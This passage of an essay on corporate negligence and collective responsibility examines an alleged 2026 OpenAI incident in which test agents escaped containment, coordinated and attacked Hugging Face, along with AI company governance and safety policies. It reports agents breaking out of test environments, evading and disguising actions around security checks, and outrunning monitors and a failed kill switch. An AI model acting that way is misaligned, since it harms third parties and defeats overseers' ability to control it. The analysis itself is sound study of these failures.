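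| 27 June | Agents misused a shared software service during an ExploitGym run | Responders traced an alert to the run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The service failed late on 4 July after days of heavy use by agents | On 5 and 6 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it, shut it down and closed the known gaps |
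| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp that agents were coordinating |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Nobody connected the tests with an attack |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

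OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise the alarm until six days after the attack had ended. Even then, staff made the connection partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that it had already done so.

The alert of 27 June is the most important entry. Responders investigated it and correctly identified the cause, so it was not lost among false alarms. From that day, people whose job was to deal with such dangers knew that agents were communicating and moving around OpenAI's network without approval. It is less clear that they saw a danger to other companies. The team that had noticed forbidden internet access in May had the information that pointed to that danger. OpenAI's situation was therefore close to the imagined case of the two engineers who each know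 half of a danger and never talk.

Responders did competent work on 5 and 6 July, closing the gaps they had found and reporting the flaw to the software's maker. But they treated the takeover mainly as a software fault, when it was also evidence of what the agents would do if they were stuck. By the early hours of 8 July, agents had reached the internet through another gap. This fits Fricker's concept of inferential inertia well, if we extend it beyond prejudice as before. OpenAI had the information and acted on part of it, but did not draw the most important conclusion from it.

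### The disclosure of 20 July

OpenAI had also received a warning from another part of its research. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff had told the model to post the results of one experiment only to an internal Slack channel. It spent an hour getting round the restrictions on its test environment and then posted the results on a public website, because the experiment's general instructions were to post them there. In another case it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security check blocked the attempt, it disguised what it was doing.

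OpenAI stopped using the model internally, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that looks at a whole series of actions rather than each one separately. Then it restored limited access. This is a good response, and it answers part of Robinson's criticism, since OpenAI paused before anyone outside the company had suffered serious harm.

It also makes the July attack harder to excuse. OpenAI had restored access several weeks before it published the post, so it almost certainly knew before the attack that a persistent model may break out of a test environment to finish a task, and that somebody needs to watch the whole course of such a model's work. But according to its technical report, its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding, not on research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted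 its security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but OpenAI already understood the precaution and used it elsewhere.

The post appeared the same day that OpenAI connected its agents with Hugging Face. According to the post, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That may have been true of the model in question, and OpenAI announced the attack a day later. But anyone who read only the post would have thought OpenAI had the problem largely under control.

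### Was it misfortune, negligence or recklessness?

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. It also says the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and that this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Its responders had procedures for security breaches and for safety problems, but this incident was both at once. OpenAI's planned reforms include specifying who may pause a run when a model misbehaves, which suggests this had not been clear enough.

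Inexperience is a fair defence for what happened in May, and people tend to exaggerate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome. But the defence gets weaker with each warning. Suppose a zoo's leopard escapes its enclosure through a gap in the fence, and the keepers mend the gap and put the leopard back. Even if they had no way of knowing about a second gap, they knew the leopard was looking for one, so they should have watched it. OpenAI was in much the same position by 7 July, whether or not it could have discovered the next flaw in advance.

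OpenAI had a good reason to run such tests. A company that doesn't know how well its models can hack will struggle to design safeguards for them, and a test with all the safeguards on would give misleading results. But that reason also has to justify resuming the tests two days after finding the takeover, without monitoring that could reveal what the agents were planning. A delay of a week or two would have done OpenAI little harm, and no customers were waiting for the prototype. The people exposed to the risk were at other companies, and nobody had asked them whether they accepted it.

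The published record therefore supports the conclusion that OpenAI was negligent from 27 June at the latest. Its conduct seems to have been a gross departure from reasonable care, in the Model Penal Code's terms, because it had already confirmed that its agents were breaking out and did not stop the run in June or the restart in July. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches a similar view from the standpoint of corporate security, pointing to missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance.

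Some politicians have gone further. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" when he opened an inquiry in September. California sued the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before it. No court has tested these claims, and "ignored or missed" could describe either recklessness (ignoring the signs) or negligence (missing them).

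Two facts could settle whether OpenAI was reckless. One is who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether they had heard about the internet access in May. The other is whether executives already knew that the monitoring was inadequate, as the House Democrats' letter to Sam Altman claims. If the letter is right, OpenAI's leaders accepted inadequate monitoring for the sake of speed, and that would be reckless. But the letter's account is third-hand, so the evidence does not yet establish recklessness, though it is a serious possibility.

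### The same failure in September

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring. Under a rule set in its August report, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

California's complaint alleges, according to IBTimes UK, that on 20 September an agent in a training run escaped its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI reportedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson cited a "kill switch" that had failed to stop a rogue agent. He was apparently referring to the same episode.

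Detection had improved enormously since July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that agents were back on the internet. The ability to stop the activity had improved much less. In both June and September, the warning got through but the run continued. In June people decided to let it continue, while in September nothing stopped it until people intervened.

The September episode did much less damage than the July attack, but in one respect it is better evidence of recklessness, because by then everyone at OpenAI must have known that agents might escape. The company had written in August that it was still working on a way to end tests automatically if staff didn't respond to an alert, so it knew this protection was incomplete. Whether it was reckless to train such models in the meantime depends on how much OpenAI could reasonably expect from its other new controls. Those controls did catch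 the agent quickly, which counts in the company's favour. If the complaint is accurate, the two-hour delay was at least negligent.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blaming an "internal culture" at OpenAI that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, which amounts to a charge of institutional vice. The repeated failure to stop a run after a warning supports the charge, especially as the second failure came after the company had changed its rules. The early pause of the long-horizon model counts against it, because OpenAI noticed a danger, stopped and learned from it. The record fits a company that responds well to a problem in one department but doesn't reliably apply the lesson in the next. This tendency is a good candidate for an institutional vice, but a few months is a short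 time in which to show that it would outlast the people involved.

### What OpenAI told other people

OpenAI informed Hugging Face the day it made the connection, and the public the next day. In August it published a report admitting that staff had let the June run continue, a fact an arrogant company would have been tempted to leave out. It also let Wijk and colleagues work at its offices for six days and read more than a thousand unedited transcripts.

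But the outside reviewers could not check who at OpenAI had known what. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists other matters outside the agreed scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it investigated. So the timeline of warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, which is still fairly credible because much of it embarrasses the company.

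OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the reviewers' report. The reviewers say they noted any important removal and stand by their conclusions. They also admit that in some judgement calls they considered the risk that companies would stop inviting outsiders in. Commenters on LessWrong, where the report also appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that the review was too narrow, and one argued against calling it independent. That seems too harsh on the description of the agents' behaviour, but it is a fair warning about everything the reviewers were not allowed to examine.

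According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, but had made only 27 of these cases public by the time of the lawsuit. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks, and most of the incidents may have been minor, but outsiders can't judge how serious they were without descriptions. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents and responded to its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has been "extensive and transparent" in its efforts to understand the problem, has notified the organisations affected and will keep working with the attorney general.

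Some of the alleged incidents could affect people who have never used an AI model. The complaint mentions Australian government websites, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* says the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. The best test of candour in such a case is how many days the company took to tell the government concerned after discovering the incident. A government that knows can close the gap and warn patients, and an apology months later can't undo the delay. OpenAI told Hugging Face less than a day after making the connection. It could publish the same figure for each of the other incidents without revealing technical secrets. If it told large, well-informed victims at once and let others wait, the speed of the Hugging Face disclosure would be weak evidence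 of its character.

The state also accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI did say this, its own report contradicts the claim, because the monitoring did not properly cover research tests. The claim could have been an honest mistake by people who did not know how the tests were run, but it would still be negligent to promise the public oversight without checking.

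### Other companies and a shared contractor

According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that California seemed to be targeting only OpenAI for a problem that "every major AI lab" had identified. His complaint has some merit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, presumably including Google and Meta. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests.

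If careful and careless companies all have such incidents, having one is weak evidence of negligence. But every company knows about the problem, so this defence works best for a company's first escape and hardly at all for its third. It also doesn't excuse ignoring an alert, because even if nobody can guarantee containment, staff can still stop a run when they see agents breaking out.

Companies sometimes have outside organisations run tests for them, which makes it harder to tell whose character an incident reveals. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as separate from incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI models. If one contractor's mistake lets several companies' models escape, counting each escape separately would make the industry look more careless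 than it is.

Using a contractor doesn't remove a company's own responsibility. Suppose a contractor wrongly tells three companies that a test has no internet connection. The first company checks the set-up as carefully as anyone could expect but misses the connection, so any harm is a misfortune. The second is negligent because it takes the contractor's word even though its model is known to be good at hacking. The third learns that a model has escaped but lets the remaining tests run because it wants the results, which is reckless unless it has a much better reason.

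To place Anthropic, Google or Meta among these three, we would need to know what each company checked and what it did after the first sign of trouble. A tally of incidents doesn't include that information, so we can't use it to judge any of them reckless or negligent, or to clear them. OpenAI may look worse than the others partly because it published a detailed timeline of its own mistakes.

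## Does the fault lie in the company, its leaders or the competition between companies?

OpenAI's spokesman shifted the blame from the company to the industry when he complained that California was targeting one company for a problem every major lab has. One could also blame the managers who let the July tests resume. On either view, calling OpenAI itself negligent would blame the wrong party.

### Blaming the people who decided

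In *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), the philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued that the blame belongs to individuals. In his view, an agent is morally responsible for an act only if it forms the intention and carries out the act with its own body, and a corporation has no body apart from its members. If a factory dumps poison in a river, the people who decided to do it and the people who opened the valve are responsible.

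Velasquez also thought blaming corporations has bad effects. Once the public has seen a company punished, it may lose interest in the people who made the decision, who then have little reason to behave differently next time. The punishment falls on shareholders and employees who had no part in the decision. For example, a large penalty in California's lawsuit would cost OpenAI's nonprofit parent and many OpenAI employees money, since they own shares, but the public still doesn't know who approved the restart on 7 July.

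Investigators have good reason to look beyond the company. But they may have to start there, because outsiders often can't tell who decided what until they know how the company makes decisions.

### Wrongs that nobody answers for

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit discuss the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked thought he had seen the crewman coming, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Captains had asked for one, but managers had refused. The official inquiry found "the disease of sloppiness" at every level of the company. Prosecutors charged the company with manslaughter, but the judge ordered an acquittal because the prosecutors could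 not prove that anyone senior enough was guilty.

List and Pettit conclude that if we blame only individuals, nobody will be held responsible for some wrongs. People could even design organisations so that everyone in them always has an excuse. The board that votes separately on three conditions could release a model that all three directors oppose, and each could truthfully say he had seen a reason to stop it.

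Velasquez could reply that a harm nobody culpably caused is simply an accident, but a better-run ferry company would have fitted the light. A stronger reply would be that our wish for a culprit doesn't make the company a suitable one. List and Pettit therefore argue that a group is fit to be held responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge what is at stake, and controls what it does. A frontier AI company with a board, safety reviews and the power to cancel a launch seems to meet all three conditions.

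Australian criminal law leaves much the same gap. Collins explains that a company is generally guilty only if an employee, agent or officer has committed an offence while doing their job. The law also has a provision on "corporate culture", but prosecutors have rarely used it.

Blaming the company doesn't reduce its members' blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Michael Zimmerman's example of several people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. It would be odd if each of them became less guilty because one more person had joined in. Similarly, a company can be fully to blame for giving nobody the job of stopping a dangerous test, and a manager can be fully to blame for ignoring an alert about it.

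### Would the fault survive a new leader?

To find out where a fault lies, we can ask whether it persists after a change of leader and whether companies facing the same competition behave differently. We need both answers, since a fault may outlast a chief executive only because the market hasn't changed.

| Where the fault mainly lies | After a new leader takes over | Among companies under the same competition |
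|---|---|---|
| The leader | It should fade | They differ, depending on who leads them |
| The company | It should persist | They differ, even under similar leaders |
| The competition | It should persist | They behave much alike |

Macpherson and Casey both found the Metropolitan Police institutionally racist. Five other Commissioners served between Condon, who led the force when Macpherson reported, and Rowley, who led it when Casey did. The force also has no commercial rivals, so neither its leaders nor market competition can easily explain why both reviews made this finding.

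There is little evidence yet of whether an AI company's faults would outlast its leader, because these companies have rarely changed leaders. Altman has led OpenAI since 2019, Amodei has led Anthropic since its founding in 2021, and Musk and Zuckerberg still run the companies they founded. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days, far too soon for anyone else to change the company.

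Leike's and Robinson's complaints, made more than two years apart, suggest that a fault at OpenAI persisted even as its safety staff changed. But Altman was in charge throughout, so the fault could be his. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, has both different leaders and a different structure. Neither company's record can show how much of its character depends on its current chief executive until someone else has run it for a few years.

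### What the companies say about competition

More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They also said that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but they did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

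In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He blamed a commercial "race to the bottom" for making the risks worse. He also warned against dismissing the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents. The first step of his three-step plan was to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. But he thought that limiting the rate of progress required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries, partly with government help because such agreements may be legally difficult, and then with authoritarian governments.

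Neither text quite claims that a company cannot slow down alone. Competitive pressure makes slowing down harder, but companies can respond to the same pressure differently. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and Meta held back its Muse assistant for several months. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's safety framework far above Google DeepMind's on whistleblowing. Such differences would be hard to explain if competition determined everything.

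Competition seems to explain some of what the companies have in common. The leading four have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, according to the reviewers for the AI Safety Index, and they are all still trying to build more capable models. One would expect this if each fears falling behind. But competition doesn't explain why OpenAI let a test continue in June after an alert, since stopping it would have been only a small setback.

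Competition is also partly the companies' own doing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. If so, one firm can change what its rivals compete over. But thezvi objects that Anthropic's own racing also encourages its rivals to race faster, and he thinks even its best practices fall far short of what is needed.

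### Slowing down alone

Whether a company achieves anything by slowing down alone depends on the kind of danger. Suppose five companies each cause an average of 0.2 serious accidents a year. If one halves its rate by testing more slowly, it prevents an average of 0.1 serious accidents a year, whatever the other four do. That company would have little basis for claiming that safer tests are pointless unless its rivals adopt them too.

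If the danger depends instead on when anyone first builds a system that nobody can control, the fastest company sets the date. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, describes this as a "weakest link" problem, because one company that refuses to slow down can defeat everyone else's efforts. The leading company can still delay that date on its own. If it is three months ahead and slows down by six, its rival gets there first, but three months later than the leader would have. If it slows down by only two, it gains two months for safety work and stays ahead. Since Anthropic rewrote its pledge to pause in February 2026, the pledge has depended on the company having a significant lead.

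Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that every lab has both "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely, and that Meta delayed Muse without asking anyone else to do the same. Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store after its release, so the delay can't have ruined Meta's chances. But the signatories were worried about falling behind in automated AI research, which is different from delaying an assistant.

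Zuckerberg also argued that companies face liability for harm and that customers will avoid agents that don't do what customers want. Customer pressure should help with faults that customers notice, but it helps less when an AI agent attacks a company that never bought it. Liability wouldn't help after human extinction, because no court could compensate anyone.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants companies to develop AI "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*). In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Huang treats safety as an engineering problem and says companies should not release anything they aren't confident is safe. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that a few weeks earlier he had said labs should pace themselves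 if they felt out of control, and that he now puts the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%. If he is wrong about that chance, his advice to develop AI as fast as possible is dangerous, but he and Zuckerberg do hold each company responsible for its own conduct. People who think only coordination can work risk excusing that conduct.

Other critics of Amodei made this point more sharply. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that David Sacks, a technology investor, said nothing was stopping the companies from agreeing not to build superintelligence. Even Altman, who supported Amodei, said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to improve its own safety.

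Each side has an interest in its own position. A slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public would add to the pressure Amodei complains about, and no rival is forcing Anthropic to do so this year.

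### Directors, managers and staff who stay

Competition may reduce the blame that members of a company deserve, but not equally for all of them. Collins argues that members should bear the costs of an organisation's wrongdoing in proportion to how far they are implicated in it, and that some wrongs implicate only a few members.

Directors have the most control over a company's lasting faults, because they choose the chief executive and can change who has the power to stop a release. They may know nothing about a particular test and still be to blame if they never asked who could stop it. Managers are to blame for ignoring warnings, and also for rewarding speed so heavily that nobody brings them any. The on-call staff who advised that OpenAI's June test didn't need to stop made a serious mistake. But they deserve less blame if, as OpenAI's later reforms suggest, the company had never made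 clear who could pause the test.

Many employees object and stay. Commenting on the July statement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the world is in "a deadly race" towards AI that improves itself. His colleague Micah Carroll, who works on the risk that models won't act as people intend, feared that the margins for error would shrink. By Fricker's definition, employees who refuse to join a bad collective commitment are stowaways and don't share the vice. Yet they may still contribute to the harm, as when an engineer argues against a launch and then writes the code for it.

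Staying at an AI company can be the better choice, especially for someone whose job is to find dangerous faults, and the company may become more reckless if cautious people leave. But "someone worse would replace me" is the same argument a company makes when it says a less careful rival would build the technology anyway, and it needs the same kind of evidence. A researcher who has stopped a bad release, or made one safer, has a much better case for staying than one whose warnings have changed nothing in three years.

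Employees can also be to blame for the atmosphere they help create. Larry May, another philosopher discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people whose attitudes sustain a racist climate share responsibility for racist violence even if they take no part in it. Similarly, a colleague who jokes about perfectionists whenever someone asks for another week of tests bears some responsibility for the problems those tests would have caught.

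Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed the July statement. Unlike a junior researcher, they can help decide how fast their companies move, so their signatures are a weak form of objection unless they also use that authority.

### Is the AI industry irresponsible?

If competition among the companies causes harm that none of them intends, perhaps the industry has a vice of its own. Most theories of collective responsibility require a group with joint knowledge, intentions and actions. But Astola (2022), in *Collective Responsibility Should be Treated as a Virtue*, points out that disorganised groups often cause the worst problems. She proposes treating responsibility as a virtue that a group can have or lack. When it is hard to say whether a group is responsible *for* something, we can still ask whether it is a responsible or an irresponsible group.

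The proposal stretches the idea of character a long way. Cordell contrasts real virtues with metaphorical ones, as when people speak of "the cruel sea", and a crowd that blocks a road may be inconsiderate only metaphorically. But the AI industry is more than a crowd, because it has a few leading companies whose heads know one another and answer one another's proposals within hours. It fits what May calls a putative group, which has enough leadership and solidarity to organise itself but hasn't yet done so.

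Virginia Held's example, also from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests what such a group might be to blame for. Three pedestrians find an injured man trapped in a collapsed building. They can't agree on what to do or how to decide, so nobody stops the bleeding. Held blames the three as a group for failing to organise themselves. The Encyclopedia replies that the man mainly needed one person with the sense to act, which is close to Zuckerberg's advice to the AI companies. Both can be right. Each company should fix the dangers it can fix alone, and together they should set up a way to deal with the rest.

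The AI companies have begun to organise. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In December, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review its compliance by the end of January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). These steps make each company easier to check, but they don't give the companies a way to decide together how fast to develop AI.

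On Astola's question, the industry still looks irresponsible about the pace of development. Its members recognise a common danger, and most say they need a common answer, but they haven't agreed on one. Blaming the industry has the drawback Velasquez saw in blaming corporations, because each company could hide behind the industry as managers hide behind a company. Blame for the industry should add to, not replace, the blame that particular companies deserve for their own tests and launches.

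## Can boards, trusts and written policies hold a company to its commitments?

A promise to put safety first is easy for a company to keep until it conflicts with a launch. By then the people who made the promise may have left, or may want the launch as much as anyone else. Companies therefore set up boards, trusts and written policies to keep such promises in force when few people want to keep them.

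### How a group forms a habit

*Virtuous Collective Attention* (Kaeslin 2024) argues that a group cannot be virtuous without arrangements of this kind. Fricker requires a virtuous group to achieve its good end reliably, but she doesn't explain how a group becomes reliable. Kaeslin looks for the answer in Aristotle, who on the usual reading distinguishes what people are committed to, what they are inclined to do and what they actually do. A weak-willed person is committed to eating healthily but eats the sweets. A self-controlled person eats the healthy food but still wants the sweets. A virtuous person has trained her desires so that she no longer wants the sweets, which makes her good conduct more stable.

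A group has no body or feelings to train, so Kaeslin thinks it needs policies, rules and procedures to keep its members acting on a commitment even when they don't feel like it. She imagines a research group that helps people whose experiences others have misdescribed, as when colleagues call harassment "flirting". If the members have merely agreed to help, a request may wait until one of them feels like dealing with it. A rule that someone must follow up every request within a week, and a plan for who takes over when a colleague doesn't turn up, would stop the work from depending on anyone's mood. The rules don't have to be written down. For example, friends who clean their neighbourhood's streets every week could keep the habit going by admitting only people who become friends too.

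Kaeslin thinks a group without procedures won't pursue a good end even most of the time. She doesn't think procedures guarantee anything, and she doesn't claim they make a group good, since a group can just as easily build a bad commitment into its rules.

Kaeslin also holds that a group's inclinations always match its original commitments, because the group creates its procedures later to serve those commitments. That seems wrong for an AI company. By the time it writes a safety policy, it may already pay its staff in shares and praise teams for launching on time, and these practices incline it towards launching. Such a company can be weak-willed even if everyone who signed the policy meant it. At best, the policy gives it self-control. Kaeslin wouldn't call that full virtue, but people outside the company could accept it as long as it lasted.

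Whether a company keeps a commitment depends partly on money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch would cost a company $2 billion, while breaking its promise to delay would cost $500 million in lost trust and departing staff. The company will probably break the promise, although it would have kept it if the delay had cost only $300 million. The company can make the promise more likely to hold by making it more expensive to break, for example by publishing it, or by giving the decision to people who don't lose money from a delay.

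### Five days in November 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled the whole company. The directors had a duty to the mission rather than to investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman.

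The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman clearly had the power to do so. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many employees also stood to lose money because the dismissal had put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors lost their seats.

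The law firm that later reviewed the chief executive's dismissal for OpenAI concluded that worries about product safety had not caused it. The dismissal is therefore not a clean test of whether the board could have stopped a dangerous launch, although people often describe it as a safety-minded board losing to commercial pressure. It does show that directors with the power to dismiss a chief executive could not make anyone work for his successor.

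Kaeslin's account helps explain why. She thinks a group is made up of roles, and each role carries the group's commitment no matter who fills it. OpenAI had built the nonprofit's authority into the directors' roles but hardly into those of the staff, who treated the dismissal as an attack on the company. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive needs employees who see this as part of the board's job, and it probably needs to explain itself to them much better than OpenAI's board did.

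### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors through special shares, so this power doesn't depend on the size of its stake. On questions of safety and security, those directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

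On paper, this veto is stronger than the old board's, since the committee can stop one model without firing anyone. Staff are much less likely to revolt over a postponed launch than over the loss of their chief executive. But as far as the public knows, the committee has not yet halted a release. Its veto would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because that came from an internal test. The overlap between the two boards may make the committee less willing to use its veto.

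OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public, as does Anthropic. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test*, Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, the state whose law governs many large American companies, warns that shareholders can weaken a company's good intentions. He welcomes the move by leading AI companies to become public benefit corporations, which must weigh the interests of society as well as profit. But he points out that shareholders usually have most of the power over who sits on the board, even in these companies. When competitors have fewer scruples, he argues, shareholders demand that their own company keep up, and its leaders' resolve weakens.

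The Foundation's special shares are meant to prevent this, because new shareholders could not vote the directors out. But they could still sell their shares after a delay, and staff with savings in those shares would notice. In 2023, pressure from people who had no vote on the board defeated it.

Strine suggests letting employees elect some directors, or at least requiring a board committee on the treatment of the workforce. The events of 2023 are a reason to be cautious about relying on elected directors for safety, since OpenAI's staff would presumably have elected people who supported Altman. Strine also proposes a system for regularly informing directors how safely the company's products are working. This is more modest and probably more useful here, because a board cannot act on a danger nobody has reported to it.

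### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, relies on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees own no shares for their own benefit, but a special class of stock lets them elect a majority of the directors. A large enough majority of the ordinary stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects investors from foolish trustees, but it makes the trust weakest when nearly all the investors want the same thing, such as an early launch. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, the trust's strength will depend a good deal on who holds the votes that count towards that majority.

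The trust's part in safety decisions has grown. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board needs only to consult the trust before changing the policy. But the company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, and both the board and the trust must approve any report that justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. Since April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of the risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, according to the public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

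The approval requirement rightly applies when a company argues that "our rivals would do it anyway," because that is the argument a company is most likely to accept too easily. So far there is no public case of the trust refusing approval.

Meta has nothing comparable. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of the company, but his shares carry extra votes, which give him about three-fifths of the total vote and let him choose the whole board. This protects Meta from impatient shareholders better than any trust would. He was able to delay the Muse assistant for months without fearing for his job. But nobody at Meta could have made him delay it, and nobody could stop him from launching the next model early. The delay is good evidence of Zuckerberg's caution, but much weaker evidence of how Meta would act under someone else.

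### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI.

The policy matched dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, for example, a model that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make biological weapons required a set of protections called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop most criminals from stealing the model. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place at once, it had to find temporary measures that were just as good or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also committed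 the company to pausing the training of any equally capable model until its security was adequate.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, provided Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This is how the two versions compare:

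| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Pause training, and use equivalent temporary measures or withdraw the model | No general promise to pause, though Anthropic may choose to |
| A rival goes ahead without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | Anthropic may go ahead, but the board and trust must approve if the case rests largely on rivals' risks |
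| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Pause, as in the first row | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | Pause, as in the first row | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Williams and Freund describe the main change as one of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if others didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

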